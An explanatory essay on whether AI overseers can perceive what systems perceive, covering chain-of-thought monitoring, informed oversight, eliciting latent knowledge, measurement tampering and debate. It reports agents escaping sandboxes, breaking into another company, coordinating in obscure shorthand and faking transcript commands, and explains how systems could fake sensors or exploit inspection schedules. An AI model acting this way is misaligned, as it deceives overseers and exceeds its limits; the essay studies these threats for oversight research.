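# Should overseers perceive everything an AI system perceives and emits?

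## What would it mean for an overseer to perceive everything?

Overseeing an AI system means watching what it does, judging whether it does what it should, and stepping in when it does not. When AI programs mostly returned a label or a paragraph, people could do this by looking at the output. Developers now deploy language models as agents, which work through a task over many steps, searching files, running code, writing to other programs and spending money, often with nobody approving each step. An agent's inputs and outputs include far more than its final answer, and some are in forms no person can read, such as radar returns, binary files or long lists of numbers.

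One response is to require that an overseer be able to perceive everything the system perceives and emits. The overseer is whoever judges the system and can correct it, either a person or people assisted by other AI systems. Depending on what "everything" includes and what counts as perceiving it, the requirement could mean anything from keeping a good archive to banning whole families of AI design.

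### One agent, one task

A company that manages rented flats might use an AI agent to arrange repairs. A tenant emails to say that the boiler is leaking and attaches a photo. The agent's inputs are the email, the photo and the boiler's service history, which it looks up. In its internal reasoning, it considers that the photo shows water under a valve, the warranty has run out, the tenant is away on Thursday, and the company lets it spend up to £300 without asking. It writes down some of this reasoning, but much of it goes unwritten. It also exchanges messages about times and prices with the plumbing firm's own agent. Finally, it books Tuesday at ten, pays a deposit and emails the tenant. For each of these actions it calls an outside program, which engineers call a tool. The tool trace is the record of what the agent sent to each tool, what came back and what changed.

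Information enters, moves within or leaves an AI system through four channels: inputs, internal reasoning, messages between agents, and actions. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a research body inside the British government, uses a slightly different list in *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* Its four "oversight surfaces" are internal activations, chain of thought, external actions and inter-agent communication. This list splits internal reasoning into its unwritten and written parts and leaves out inputs. Inputs matter in the boiler example. If the agent calls out an emergency plumber at three times the normal rate, whether that was sensible depends on the photo. An overseer who sees only the booking and the payment cannot tell whether the problem was a burst pipe or a drip.

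### What goes on inside a language model

A language model works on tokens, pieces of text about as long as a short word or part of a longer one. Software cuts the tenant's email into tokens, and the model turns each into a list of several thousand numbers. (Many models treat a photo in much the same way, square by square.) The lists then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer revises them, so that the list at the word "leaking" comes to reflect what is leaking and how badly. The list at one position is called a hidden state, and it represents what the model has computed at that point in its input. Researchers use the broader term "activations" for all the numbers a model computes along the way.

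To use context, the model has to move information between positions. At each layer it computes three further lists from every hidden state: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query *q* at the current position with the key *k* at each position up to that point, and turns the comparisons into weights:

weight on position j = exp(q · kⱼ / √d) / Σᵢ exp(q · kᵢ / √d)

Here *d* is the length of the query and key lists, and the weights add up to one. The model averages the values using these weights and adds the result to the current hidden state. The keys and values for earlier text don't change as the model writes, so the software stores them in the KV cache instead of recomputing them, and the model reads the cache each time it produces a token. After the last layer, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats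 the process.

The token is the only part of this loop that a person can read, and it is a very small part. In Llama 3 70B, an open model that Meta released in 2024, the vocabulary has about 128,000 entries, so one token carries at most 17 bits. A hidden state in the same model has 8,192 numbers of 16 bits each, or about 131,000 bits. The KV cache grows by roughly a third of a megabyte per token, so an email of a thousand tokens adds more than 300 megabytes. Anyone who has the text and the model's weights (the numbers fixed in training) can recompute the hidden states and the KV cache, up to rounding, by running the model over the same text.

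Chain of thought is the text a model writes for itself while working on a task, before it answers or acts. One run through the model's layers allows only a fixed number of computing steps, but each token the model writes becomes input to every later run, so the model can write down an intermediate result and keep working from it. Long reasoning in today's models therefore tends to pass through words. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), a UK AISI report drawing on interviews with 25 experts, rates this text as currently the most informative signal for monitoring. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a joint paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, calls it a new and fragile opportunity for AI safety.

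### Recording, perceiving and understanding

Calls for transparency often fail to distinguish between a record existing, someone being able to perceive its contents, and someone understanding them. Each of these conditions can hold without the next. If the property company saves its agent's KV cache to disk, it has a complete record that nobody can read. If the two agents haggle in part numbers and private shorthand, the property manager can read every character and still not understand what they agreed.

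Both gaps appeared in an incident in July 2026. OpenAI was running agents through a cybersecurity test when a large group of them escaped their sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents that should have had no contact with one another found a shared message board. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files there in under a week.

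Much of the agents' reasoning was recorded in ordinary words, but the monitor that could have read it was off. According to OpenAI's own report on the breach, quoted in *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026), the company's current chain-of-thought monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face, had it been running. This is the company's estimate of its own tool's performance, but it points to a failure to read the available record.

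People also saw things without understanding them, or at least without acting on them. In *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, Jackson and Ford (2026) write that an internal OpenAI team had seen an agent active on a message board as early as late May, and they count this among several chances the company missed. Some of the messages were hard to read because they packed agent names, task codes and abbreviations into long unbroken strings of ordinary letters.

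A record can also be false. The agents worked out how to make one command appear in a transcript while a different one ran. Wijk and colleagues found such substitutions in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, all on a small scale. The investigators had no access to the hidden states. Henry notes that they could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers could not either. The investigators therefore could not run the model on the transcripts to regenerate what it had computed.

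*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) divides the failures of chain-of-thought monitoring along similar lines. The text may omit the information that would predict the model's behaviour, it may present that information in a form that people or other models cannot easily understand, or it may be clear and the monitor may still draw the wrong conclusion. The paper treats omission as the most acute failure, because a chain of thought that adds nothing to the prompt is useless to any reader. In the other channels too, better reading cannot make up for information that was never recorded.

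### Three strengths of the requirement

"The overseer must be able to perceive everything" can thus mean at least three things, and people who argue about it often mean different ones. Below, "legible" means that a competent person can read and understand something without a translating tool.

- **(a)** The system leaves a record of everything.
- **(b)** Someone can translate everything into legible form on demand.
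- **(c)** Everything stays in legible form to begin with.

Translation requires a record, and an overseer can't go back and read even a legible message if nobody kept it.

For the repair agent, (a) means keeping the email, the photo, the reasoning text, the messages and the tool trace, and whatever is needed to reproduce the hidden states. It does not limit how the system works. Under (b), the two agents could stop writing to each other in English and exchange pieces of KV cache, so long as some tool could afterwards put the content into words. The overseer would then rely heavily on the tool, because someone who cannot read the original cannot directly check the translation. Under (c), the agents must keep writing sentences, even if caches would be faster or carry more information.

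*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) presents a choice close to the one between (b) and (c). A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. If that argument relies on the chain of thought, developers may have to intervene in training to keep the reasoning monitorable, or train another model to translate the reasoning into text that a monitor can use.

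Taken literally, (c) rules out every existing language model, because hidden states are illegible from the first layer on. Anyone who defends it therefore has to say which computation may stay illegible. The natural place to draw the line is the token, so that computation within one pass through the layers may stay illegible, but any longer reasoning has to go through text. This is safe only if a model cannot do much harm within a single pass, so the *Roadmap* calls for tests of which dangerous capabilities models have without their chain of thought.

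With that allowance, much of (c) already holds, although no rule brought it about. Taylor and colleagues observe in *Loss of Oversight* that today's systems store their memories and communicate with other systems in text. Many also reason in text. Their report describes such properties as contingent. Developers chose text because it worked, and could drop it if something else worked better.

### Who does the reading

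Automated monitors, rather than people, do most of the reading in AI oversight. These monitors are usually other AI models that go through an AI system's records and flag problems. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) says language models now commonly review an agent's actions, its chain of thought or both. According to *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026), monitors have become the main form of oversight for the agents that AI companies run internally, and companies often build these monitors from their own internal models.

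OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes an internal system in which humans respond only after four automated stages. The first stage uses activation probes, which are small classifiers that look for telltale patterns in a model's activations. A model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation follow.

The volume of material explains much of this. A transcript of one million tokens is about 750,000 English words, or some fifty hours of reading. The Hugging Face incident left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them longer than that, which was too much for people to read unaided. Hall and Thompson (2026) recount in *How reliably can AI audit AI?* that the investigators turned to AI for help and spent roughly $400,000 on it. They had to ask OpenAI to raise their processing limit from 40 million tokens a minute to 180 million and then to 400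 million.

The division of labour affects all three strengths. A bare archive, strength (a), is more useful when a machine can go through it overnight. A probe can also detect a pattern in hidden states that mean nothing to a person, which shifts the line between legible and illegible. The person then gets an alarm but may be unable to see what triggered it.

The human overseer also comes to depend on a second AI system, whose own reasoning may be no easier to inspect. Hall and Thompson ask how the investigators could know that their AI was describing the other one accurately. The investigators knew that some of its work was unreliable. Wijk and colleagues report that their classifier was especially bad at distinguishing attempts to trick the test's scorer from attempts to tamper with logs, so they merged the two categories. (c) therefore remains useful even when machines do the monitoring.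 When the underlying record is in plain language, a person can read twenty transcripts chosen at random and estimate how often the monitor was wrong. If the record consists of hidden states, the person has to rely on another tool to check the monitor.

The overseer's goal in all this is monitorability. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines it as how far the available evidence, including a system's actions and outputs, lets people work out what the system is doing and whether it is working as they intended. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) defines it more narrowly, as how well one can identify particular aspects of a model's actions, such as whether it will cause harm. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues consider an agent monitorable to the extent that it can be caught doing something undesirable. Their measurements suggest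 that many of the properties that make agents monitorable are weakening.

These definitions concern what an overseer can find out, and none of them mentions legibility. What an overseer can find out depends on the reader as well as the material, which is why OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* calls monitorability a "two-sided property". In the experiments of *Monitoring Monitorability*, a weak monitor watching a stronger agent did better with more computing time, and the extra time helped more when the monitor could also read the agent's chain of thought. Legible channels are one way to get monitorability, but either can exist without the other. The repair agent could mislead its overseer throughout while writing every word in plain English, or it could do all its thinking in hidden states and still give itself away when it tried to pay the deposit into the wrong account.

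## Why might an overseer need to know what the system knows?

An overseer who trains an AI system by scoring its actions can only reward differences that the overseer can detect. This becomes a problem when the system has information the overseer lacks. Paul Christiano, who later founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that does theoretical work on AI safety, named this the informed oversight problem. His example was plagiarism by an AI system trained to make original art. The system has studied many existing works, and if it copies an obscure one, an overseer who has never seen that work will score the copy as if it were original.

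Giving the overseer the same library doesn't fully solve this. Suppose the library holds a million paintings. The system only has to pick one to copy, but the overseer may have to compare the new piece with all of them to rule out copying. A record of which painting the system looked at while it worked would cut that to a single comparison, which is a good practical reason to keep such records. But the record won't help if the system memorised the painting during training and didn't need to look it up.

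A wiki entry, *informed oversight*, states the goal more precisely. The overseer's score for an action should be as good an estimate of the action's true worth as anyone could make with all the information the system has. The entry considers showing the overseer the system's thought processes along with its action. This would supply the missing information, but the overseer would have to understand something about how the system thinks, and the entry looks for a solution that assumes less.

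### The same-observation argument

The core of the problem takes only a few lines. In situation *g*, a diamond sits safely in a vault. In situation *b*, a thief has taken it, and a faked camera picture shows it still in place. Let o(*s*) stand for everything the overseer observes in situation *s*, and let *f* be the rule that turns observations into a score. Then:

if o(g) = o(b), then f(o(g)) = f(o(b)).

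*f* receives the same input in both situations, so it returns the same score however clever it is, even if it involves a panel of experts and a year of analysis. (If *f* involves chance, the average score is the same.) Training pushes a system towards whatever scores higher, so this score cannot push it towards *g* and away from *b*.

Suppose that on 90 of 100 nights the diamond is safe, and on the other 10 it is gone and the picture is faked to hide this. The system knows which nights are which, but the overseer sees the same picture every night. With only the picture and the overall odds, an overseer can do no better than give each night 0.9 points. An overseer with the system's information would give 1 point to each of the 90 good nights and 0 to the other 10. Both overseers give 90 points in total, but only the informed overseer's points provide training with information about which nights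 went well.

A trusting overseer, who gives a full point whenever the diamond appears to be there, can do harm by making training favour a system that fakes the picture. Suppose an honest system tries to guard the diamond, but the thief visibly steals it on 5 nights in 100. That system earns 95 points. A system that lets the thief in every night and fakes the picture earns 100.

Asking the system for the truth runs into the same difficulty if the overseer grades the answers. If thieves take the diamond on 10 of 100 nights and leave no visible sign, the overseer's best guess every night is that the diamond is safe. A system that answers honestly agrees with the overseer 90% of the time, while one that always answers "safe" agrees 100% of the time.

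### An overseer who knows at least as much

One obvious defence is to give a low score to any action whose rationale the overseer cannot follow. This gives up much of the benefit of a capable system, since plenty of actions work for reasons that are hard to discover. It is also unclear where to draw the line, because every action has some consequences the overseer understands and some it doesn't. If the overseer relents and accepts an action because it seems to have worked, the score depends on appearances again. Requiring the system to explain itself helps only partly. An overseer often needs to hear what is wrong with a plan, and a system trained to win approval has little reason to supply that. (Debate, in which a second system argues the other side, is one attempt to fill the gap.)

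Christiano also considered what it would take for the overseer to have no gap at all. In *Towards formalizing universality* he defines ascription universality. A system that answers questions, call it A, has this property if it is better informed than every computation C that is simpler than itself. A might be a large team of people with AI assistants, and C might be the AI model they oversee. Computations don't come with their beliefs labelled, so an observer has to ascribe beliefs to C by some reasonable method. The test is whether a person who hears both A's estimate and C's would ever have cause to move away from A's. Roughly, for any quantity X:

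E[X | A's estimate, C's estimate] = A's estimate.

If this holds for every reasonable way of ascribing beliefs to C, then C knows nothing that A has missed. The overseer in the vault example fails the test. Every night, the overseer puts the chance that the diamond is safe at 0.9, while the system puts it at 1 or 0, and anyone who knows both estimates should adopt the system's.

An overseer who passed the test could safely set the scores. If the agent picks one action over another because it scores higher, the overseer must think that action is better. The agent has no information that would overturn this judgment, so everyone else has reason to accept it too. A plan to deceive the overseer would fail because the overseer would know about it.

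Universality requires the overseer to know the facts the system relies on. This is less than understanding every step of its computation, but much more than perceiving every channel. In Christiano's later account of informed oversight, an agent defends a computer system from attackers. An overseer could watch every bit that crosses the network interface and learn almost nothing, because an attack can look like ordinary traffic to anyone who doesn't know how it works. Nobody has shown that a team of people, however large, can satisfy universality for a powerful model.

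### The diamond in the vault

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK), ask the narrower question of whether developers can train a system to report what it knows. They imagine the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery that protects a diamond. A model called the predictor takes in camera footage and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts the footage that would follow. The vault's software searches over many sequences and carries out the one whose predicted footage looks best to people. Some sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow, and one of these might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera while the footage still looks fine.

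The people in this story can see everything that enters and leaves the predictor (the earlier footage, the actions and the forecast), but not what happens in between. To forecast correctly that the camera will still show a diamond after an elaborate theft, the predictor has to represent the theft somehow. The paper gives no strict definition of knowledge, but one sign it gives is a feature of the model's computation that reliably tracks a fact and makes the model's predictions more accurate.

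The first proposal is to add a reporter, a component that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. Developers train it on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer, and hope that it stays honest on the hard ones. But at least two kinds of reporter could perform perfectly in training. The "direct translator" translates the predictor's picture of the world into human concepts and answers from that. The "human simulator" answers with what a person would conclude from the footage. In the easy cases people are right, so both give the same answers. When the diamond has vanished behind convincing footage, the direct translator answers that it is gone and the human simulator answers that it is there. If the people who label the training data make mistakes, the human simulator scores better in training because it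 copies those mistakes.

This matters for the weaker forms of the requirement to perceive everything. If a system's internal computation only had to be translatable on demand, an overseer would depend on a translating tool such as a reporter. A reporter that was a human simulator would pass every test its users could confidently grade, then fail in the cases where they needed it.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) tested ideas by looking for any conceivable situation, however unlikely, in which a training method would go wrong. One idea was to penalise complicated reporters, since translating a few concepts should be simpler than simulating a whole person. But a large enough predictor could represent the world so differently from the way people do that translation became the harder job. ARC then ran a prize contest, which drew 197 proposals and awarded $274,000, according to its *ELK prize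 results*. One group of entries suggested rewarding reporters whose answers vary between worlds with identical footage, because a human simulator would give the same answer in each. But a reporter could earn that reward by picking at random among the worlds consistent with the footage. ARC sorted the main families of proposals by the counterexamples it had found to them.

These counterexamples show that no method on the list is guaranteed to work, not that the methods would fail on real models. Christiano and colleagues found it plausible at first sight that training on easy questions would produce an honest reporter, because the predictor has already worked out what is going on and translating that may be the most natural way to answer. But they object that nobody can yet say which reporter training would find.

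### More sensors, and better use of them

The overseer could add cameras until the observations no longer match. Each new sensor adds to o(*s*), so fewer pairs of situations look alike. If a system can fake any one camera perfectly one time in ten, it fools three cameras that fail independently one time in a thousand. But if all three run the same flawed software, a single exploit fools them all.

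Christiano and colleagues favour using many independent sensors but are unwilling to rely on them, because a sufficiently sophisticated system might defeat them all. They also dislike the idea of having to buy ever more sensors to protect the diamond from its own security system. They count even a person who visits the vault and writes a report as a sensor. In the worst case they consider, the system incapacitates the visitor and writes the report itself.

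An example in the prize results shows how a sensor can help only up to a point. A robber puts a screen in front of the camera, and the screen shows a film of the diamond. The first attempt takes one second, and each later attempt takes half as long as the one before. By the tenth, the screen goes up between two frames and the recording contains no sign of it. A faster camera would catch that attempt but could still miss a quicker one.

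An overseer with the same data may also fail to draw the conclusions the system draws. In the report's example, an attack exploits a fact about transistors that corrupts memory under conditions that look harmless. Engineers who didn't know the physics could read a complete log of those conditions and find nothing wrong. AI assistants might teach them the physics, but Christiano and colleagues doubt that teaching can always keep up. They compare AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, with a model that can explain why a protein folds as it does, which might cost far more to train. Developers could then use a system's predictions long before they understood the reasons for them.

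The purpose of the requirement is therefore to let the overseer learn what the system learns, although its wording is about perception. An overseer who can't perceive an input is at a disadvantage if the system learns something from it that the overseer can't learn another way. To remove that disadvantage, the overseer needs evidence about what the system learned, and sometimes an explanation of it. A readable copy of everything the system took in may not provide either in a form the overseer can use.

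### Experiments with tampered measurements

Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) tested part of this problem experimentally in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*. Measurement tampering means interfering with several measurements so that they all indicate success when the task has failed. The team built four text datasets in which each example had several measurements and a true answer, which they withheld during training. In an easy, trusted portion, the measurements always matched the true answer. In the rest, some examples were "fake positives", where every measurement was positive but the true answer was negative.

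One set consists of short computer programs that act on a list called a vault, which initially contains a Diamond object. Code for a "robber" and a "protector" changes the list, and three measurements then check the highest shine of any object in the vault, the highest hardness, and whether the vault's printed description contains the word "Diamond". In one fake positive, the robber removes the diamond but an equally hard rock remains, and other lines have rewritten the code behind the shine and description measurements. Another set uses stories in which an AI system must meet a profit target and sometimes plans to fool its auditor.

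The researchers trained a model to predict the measurements, then looked for ways to turn it into a truth detector. They scored each detector by how often it rated a randomly chosen real success above a randomly chosen fake, so guessing would score 50%. In one of the better methods, they used the fact that botched tampering leaves contradictory measurements. They trained a small classifier on the model's hidden states to recognise contradictory cases, then used it to look for the same signs in cases where all the measurements agreed.

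How well this worked varied by dataset. On the programs and the stories, several methods clearly beat simple baselines, but the paper is inconsistent about how well they did. Its results section reports that every method fell well short of a detector trained on the true answers, while its discussion says the best almost matched one. On a third set, built from edited web text, the best method beat the baselines but did worse than a detector trained on the true answers. On the last set, where the task was to tell correct programs from ones that only passed their tests, no method beat the simplest baseline. Roger and colleagues suggest that the last two sets may be unrealistic, since failed tampering leaves no strong evidence in them.

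The experiments are now dated in several ways. The models had between 350 million and 7 billion parameters, and the examples were fixed, so no system was learning to evade the detector. Meanwhile, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) pursued a related idea. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes how ARC hoped to distinguish a model's prediction that the diamond will really stay from its prediction that someone will fake the picture. A later overview, *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, includes a tool for checking whether outputs look good "for the right reasons" as an optional ingredient of the programme, and its benefits depend on the ingredients working as hoped.

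Tampering with records has since happened outside benchmarks. Investigators found substituted commands in the Hugging Face transcripts, and their count of 7% excludes any fakes that left no trace.

### Where the argument can fail

The same-observation argument is valid, so any objection has to target its premises or the conclusions people draw from it. The easiest premise to attack is that the two situations look the same. Situations that look the same tonight may look different next week, when the owner opens the vault. In the earlier example, the system that lets the thief in every night and fakes the picture earned 100 points, against 95 for honest guarding. If someone opens the vault on a random 5 nights in 100 and gives no point for an empty one, the faker's score drops to 95, which ties with honest guarding. A fine of one point for each empty vault lowers it to 90, so honest guarding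 scores higher, and the overseer doesn't need to learn what the system knew on the other 95 nights.

Saunders, in *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*, proposed making rare detection count by raising the penalty as detection becomes less likely. If an inspection catches a fake with probability *p*, and an uncaught fake earns one point, then the average reward for faking falls to zero when the fine is

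L = (1 − p) / p.

With *p* at 5%, the fine is 19 points. At one in ten thousand it is 9,999 points, and at zero no fine is large enough, for the reason given in the same-observation argument. Very rare detection also trains the system poorly. At one in ten thousand, a thousand fakes would have only about a 10% chance of producing even one penalty to learn from. Saunders assumes that the system correctly understands the scheme and that its designers can specify a set of hints, at least one of which would always expose the concealment.

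Inspections must also be hard to predict. A system that can tell which nights will be inspected can work honestly on those nights and fake its work on the others. It can also avoid penalties for detected tampering either by working honestly or by hiding its tampering better. Which of these it learns in training depends on which is easier to learn, and the 2023 benchmark did not test this.

Another option is to make the system unable to cause the bad situation. If the vault's software has no access to the camera, it can't fake the picture, and the overseer needs to know only what the system is able to do. But then the software also can't repair the camera or protect it from a thief.

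When good and bad behaviour earn the same score, training favours neither. What the system then does depends on how it generalises from cases where the overseer could tell the difference. Predicting bad behaviour therefore requires a further assumption, for instance that faking is easier than doing the job or, as with the imperfect guard, that faking scores higher.

For much ordinary work, overseers can rely largely on later checks. If an agent that arranges repairs wrongly reports that a boiler is fixed, the tenant will complain. Roger and colleagues give the example of AI systems running a power plant, where the worst likely failures, such as buying electricity on the market instead of generating it, would quickly show up in untampered measurements. They expect such checks to cover many tasks if developers can train the system not to interfere with the measurements.

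Roger and colleagues also describe cases that these checks do not cover. An overseer can usually wait perhaps a week for results, and some work cannot be judged in that time. Their example is AI alignment research, where people may recognise a complete solution but be poor judges of the steps towards one. Some actions also do damage before anyone can measure it. For these, they suggest having the AI predict the measurements in advance and letting the overseer judge the prediction. The overseer is then back in the position of the people at the SmartVault, who have to decide from predicted footage whether the diamond will really be there.

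## Can an overseer judge what it cannot see?

The same-observation argument applies to an overseer whose view is fixed. Suppose instead that two AI systems have all the evidence, and that each gains by exposing the other's mistakes. If the diamond is gone and some of the evidence shows this, one of the systems can point the overseer to that evidence. The overseer can then tell the robbed vault from the safe one after examining only a small part of the evidence. On this view, the overseer needs to see the relevant part and needs a competing system with a reason to find it.

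### How a debate works

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training AI systems by having them debate each other. Two systems answer the same question, then take turns making a limited number of short statements. A human judge decides which system gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so neither system gains within it by covering for the other. Developers hold the debates during training, and afterwards the system can give its opening answer without a debate.

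The method works only if lying is harder than refuting a lie, and Irving and colleagues say experiments have to settle whether it is in any given setting. Their example of counting prime numbers shows why it might be. There are 78,498 primes below one million. Suppose one debater, the claimant, says there are 78,499. The claimant must also say how many are below 500,000, which fixes the count for the upper half. Because the total is wrong, at least one of the two counts must be too, and the other debater, the challenger, points to a wrong one. The claimant then splits that half in two and gives new counts, and the challenger again points to a wrong one.

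After about twenty rounds, only one number is left. The claimant says it is prime, and the judge checks. In total, the judge has done some simple arithmetic and tested one number out of a million. If the claimant had given honest counts throughout, there would have been no false half for the challenger to point to.

### What the theory promises

Irving and colleagues generalize this with complexity theory, which studies how much time and memory problems require. They replace the human with a judge that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Alone, this judge can solve the problems in the class P. If one AI system can give it a solution to check, it can also handle the class NP, which includes many puzzles whose solutions seem hard to find but are easy to check. With two opposed systems and a polynomial number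 of turns, it can handle all of PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if that takes exponential time. One example is perfect play in a version of Go with a limit on the number of turns.

If H is the judge and q is the question, the first debater can win when

∃x₁ ∀x₂ ∃x₃ … H(q, x₁, x₂, x₃, …) = 1.

In words, the first debater can make an opening statement x₁, answer whatever the opponent replies with a further statement x₃, and so on, until the judge says yes. The theorem assumes both debaters play perfectly and have unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues present it as an analogy and don't expect real systems to reach all of PSPACE.

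Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, worked out how little of a debate the judge has to read. Take a computation with s elementary steps. One debater writes down the result of every step, and the other points to a step whose result doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads the pointer, which takes log₂ s bits, and then three more bits, for the step's claimed result and its two inputs:

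bits read = log₂ s + 3.

For a million steps, this is about 23 bits. They also proved that if the answer depends on every one of n input bits, the judge must read at least log₂ n bits.

The judge can read so little only because the whole transcript exists and the judge can inspect any part of it. A claimant who knew in advance which 23 bits the judge would read could put the error somewhere else.

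### Six pixels of a digit

Irving and colleagues also tried a toy version with small pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was a neural network trained to recognise a digit from a few of its inked pixels, chosen at random. In the debate, two debaters that had the whole picture chose the pixels instead. One argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns revealing a pixel until the judge had four or six. They could choose misleading pixels but could not fake them. The debaters were search programs that tried thousands of continuations before each move, so the experiment came fairly close to the perfect play that the theory assumes.

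| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy, random pixels | Debate, liar free to change its claim | Debate, liar committed to one digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The middle column of debate results is the fairer comparison with random pixels, because the judge still had to choose among all ten digits. In the last column the judge chose between only two, which is easier, although the liar won if any of the nine possible lies succeeded. Commitment helped a great deal because the liar had to make every pixel fit one false answer.

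An honest debater can lose if the rules prevent it from showing the evidence that matters. The successful lies clustered around 8s and 9s. A 5 was easy to pass off as an 8, probably because debaters could reveal only inked pixels, so the honest one could not show a blank spot where an 8 would have had ink.

### Judges who had not read the story

Later experiments used arguments in words. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), people chose between two answers to hard questions about science-fiction stories they had not read. The debaters, many from New York University's debate team, had the full story and could quote short passages, which the software marked as genuine. In other sessions, for comparison, a lone adviser argued for the wrong answer half the time.

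Judges chose correctly in 84% of debates and 74% of sessions with a lone adviser. On average, a debate revealed only 3.5% of the story. Judges with a lone adviser most often erred because they had failed to draw out the key evidence, while judges of debates most often erred because the honest debater hadn't made good use of it. With GPT-4 as the debater or adviser, the researchers found no significant difference between the two formats. GPT-4 was poor at finding useful quotations and at defending wrong answers.

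In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got better results from AI debaters on the same kind of story, partly by generating sixteen versions of each argument and keeping the most persuasive.

| Experiment | Judge | No help | Lone adviser | Debate | Judge has the full story |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | People | not measured | 74% | 84% | about 92.5% (estimate) |
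| Khan and colleagues, AI debaters | People | 60% | 78% | 88% | at least 89% (estimate) |
| Khan and colleagues, AI debaters | Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |

Judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate when a lone adviser was more persuasive. Supporters of debate would hope for this result, since an overseer will face systems that get better at arguing. But the result depended on the genuine quotations. Model judges did worse when they had only the arguments, and did best when they had only the quotations. In this experiment, having two sides helped largely because they brought out evidence.

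*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the tests to nine tasks, with language models as judges. Debate beat a lone adviser throughout. On tasks where only the debaters could read an article, every judge except the weakest did better with debate than when answering alone. But every judge did best when it could read the article itself. An overseer who can read everything should therefore do so, and debate makes most sense when the material is too long or too difficult for the overseer to read.

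On the other tasks, including mathematics and logic, the judge had the same information as the debaters, and debate gave the weaker judges little or no advantage over answering alone. Kenton and colleagues read twelve logic debates that their strongest judge had got wrong and traced eleven of the errors to the judge's own faulty logic. The losing debater had often identified the flaw correctly, so more information would not have helped this judge.

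### What later debate experiments found

Research since then has concentrated on judges who have the material but lack the skill to assess it. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, had one model propose a solution to a programming problem or visual puzzle, a second copy criticise it, and a weaker model judge whether it was correct. In three of five pairings of models, debate beat a lone adviser and reduced how often judges accepted wrong solutions by 7 to 10 percentage points. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge did less of its own checking after seeing a critique. A single independent critique gave most of the benefit, and further rounds of argument added no measurable benefit.

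*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested judges who already held an opinion, which was false for half of them. The questions were about unfamiliar science and technology, such as "mirror life". Debate raised human accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a lone adviser did not improve it. With two answers to choose from, though, 57.6% is not far above guessing. When several people's votes were weighted and combined, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance.

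Debate was originally meant to train the debaters on the judge's verdicts, but all these experiments used it only to help the judge. Carro and colleagues cite two 2026 studies that did train the debaters. In one, debate training led to less reward hacking, where a system exploits flaws in its scoring, than ordinary training on AI feedback did. In the other, training with a weaker judge improved accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's mistakes.

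### Proofs that a machine can check

Some answers need no opponent because a computer can check every step. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published an AI-generated refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that any method that always solves a problem called 3-SAT must take time that grows exponentially with the number of variables. The problem is to decide whether some choice of true or false for each variable satisfies a list of conditions, each involving at most three variables. The refutations came with proofs that Lean, a proof-checking program, had verified. People could therefore trust that the steps were valid without following how the AI systems found them.

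Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows, under fixed rules, from the axioms or from earlier steps. The check is the same whether the proof came from a brilliant idea or a million failed attempts, even if the system that found it reasoned entirely in hidden states. The computation needed to check a proof depends on the finished proof, however long the search took.

Popular AI's *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (2026) notes that people must check what a formal statement says even when a machine has checked the proof. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) reports that the theorem OpenAI had Lean check is weaker than the one OpenAI announced. Anthropic's paper says that AI models compared its Lean proof with the printed version. A person can skip thousands of lines of proof but has to understand the theorem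 and the definitions it uses, or trust someone who does.

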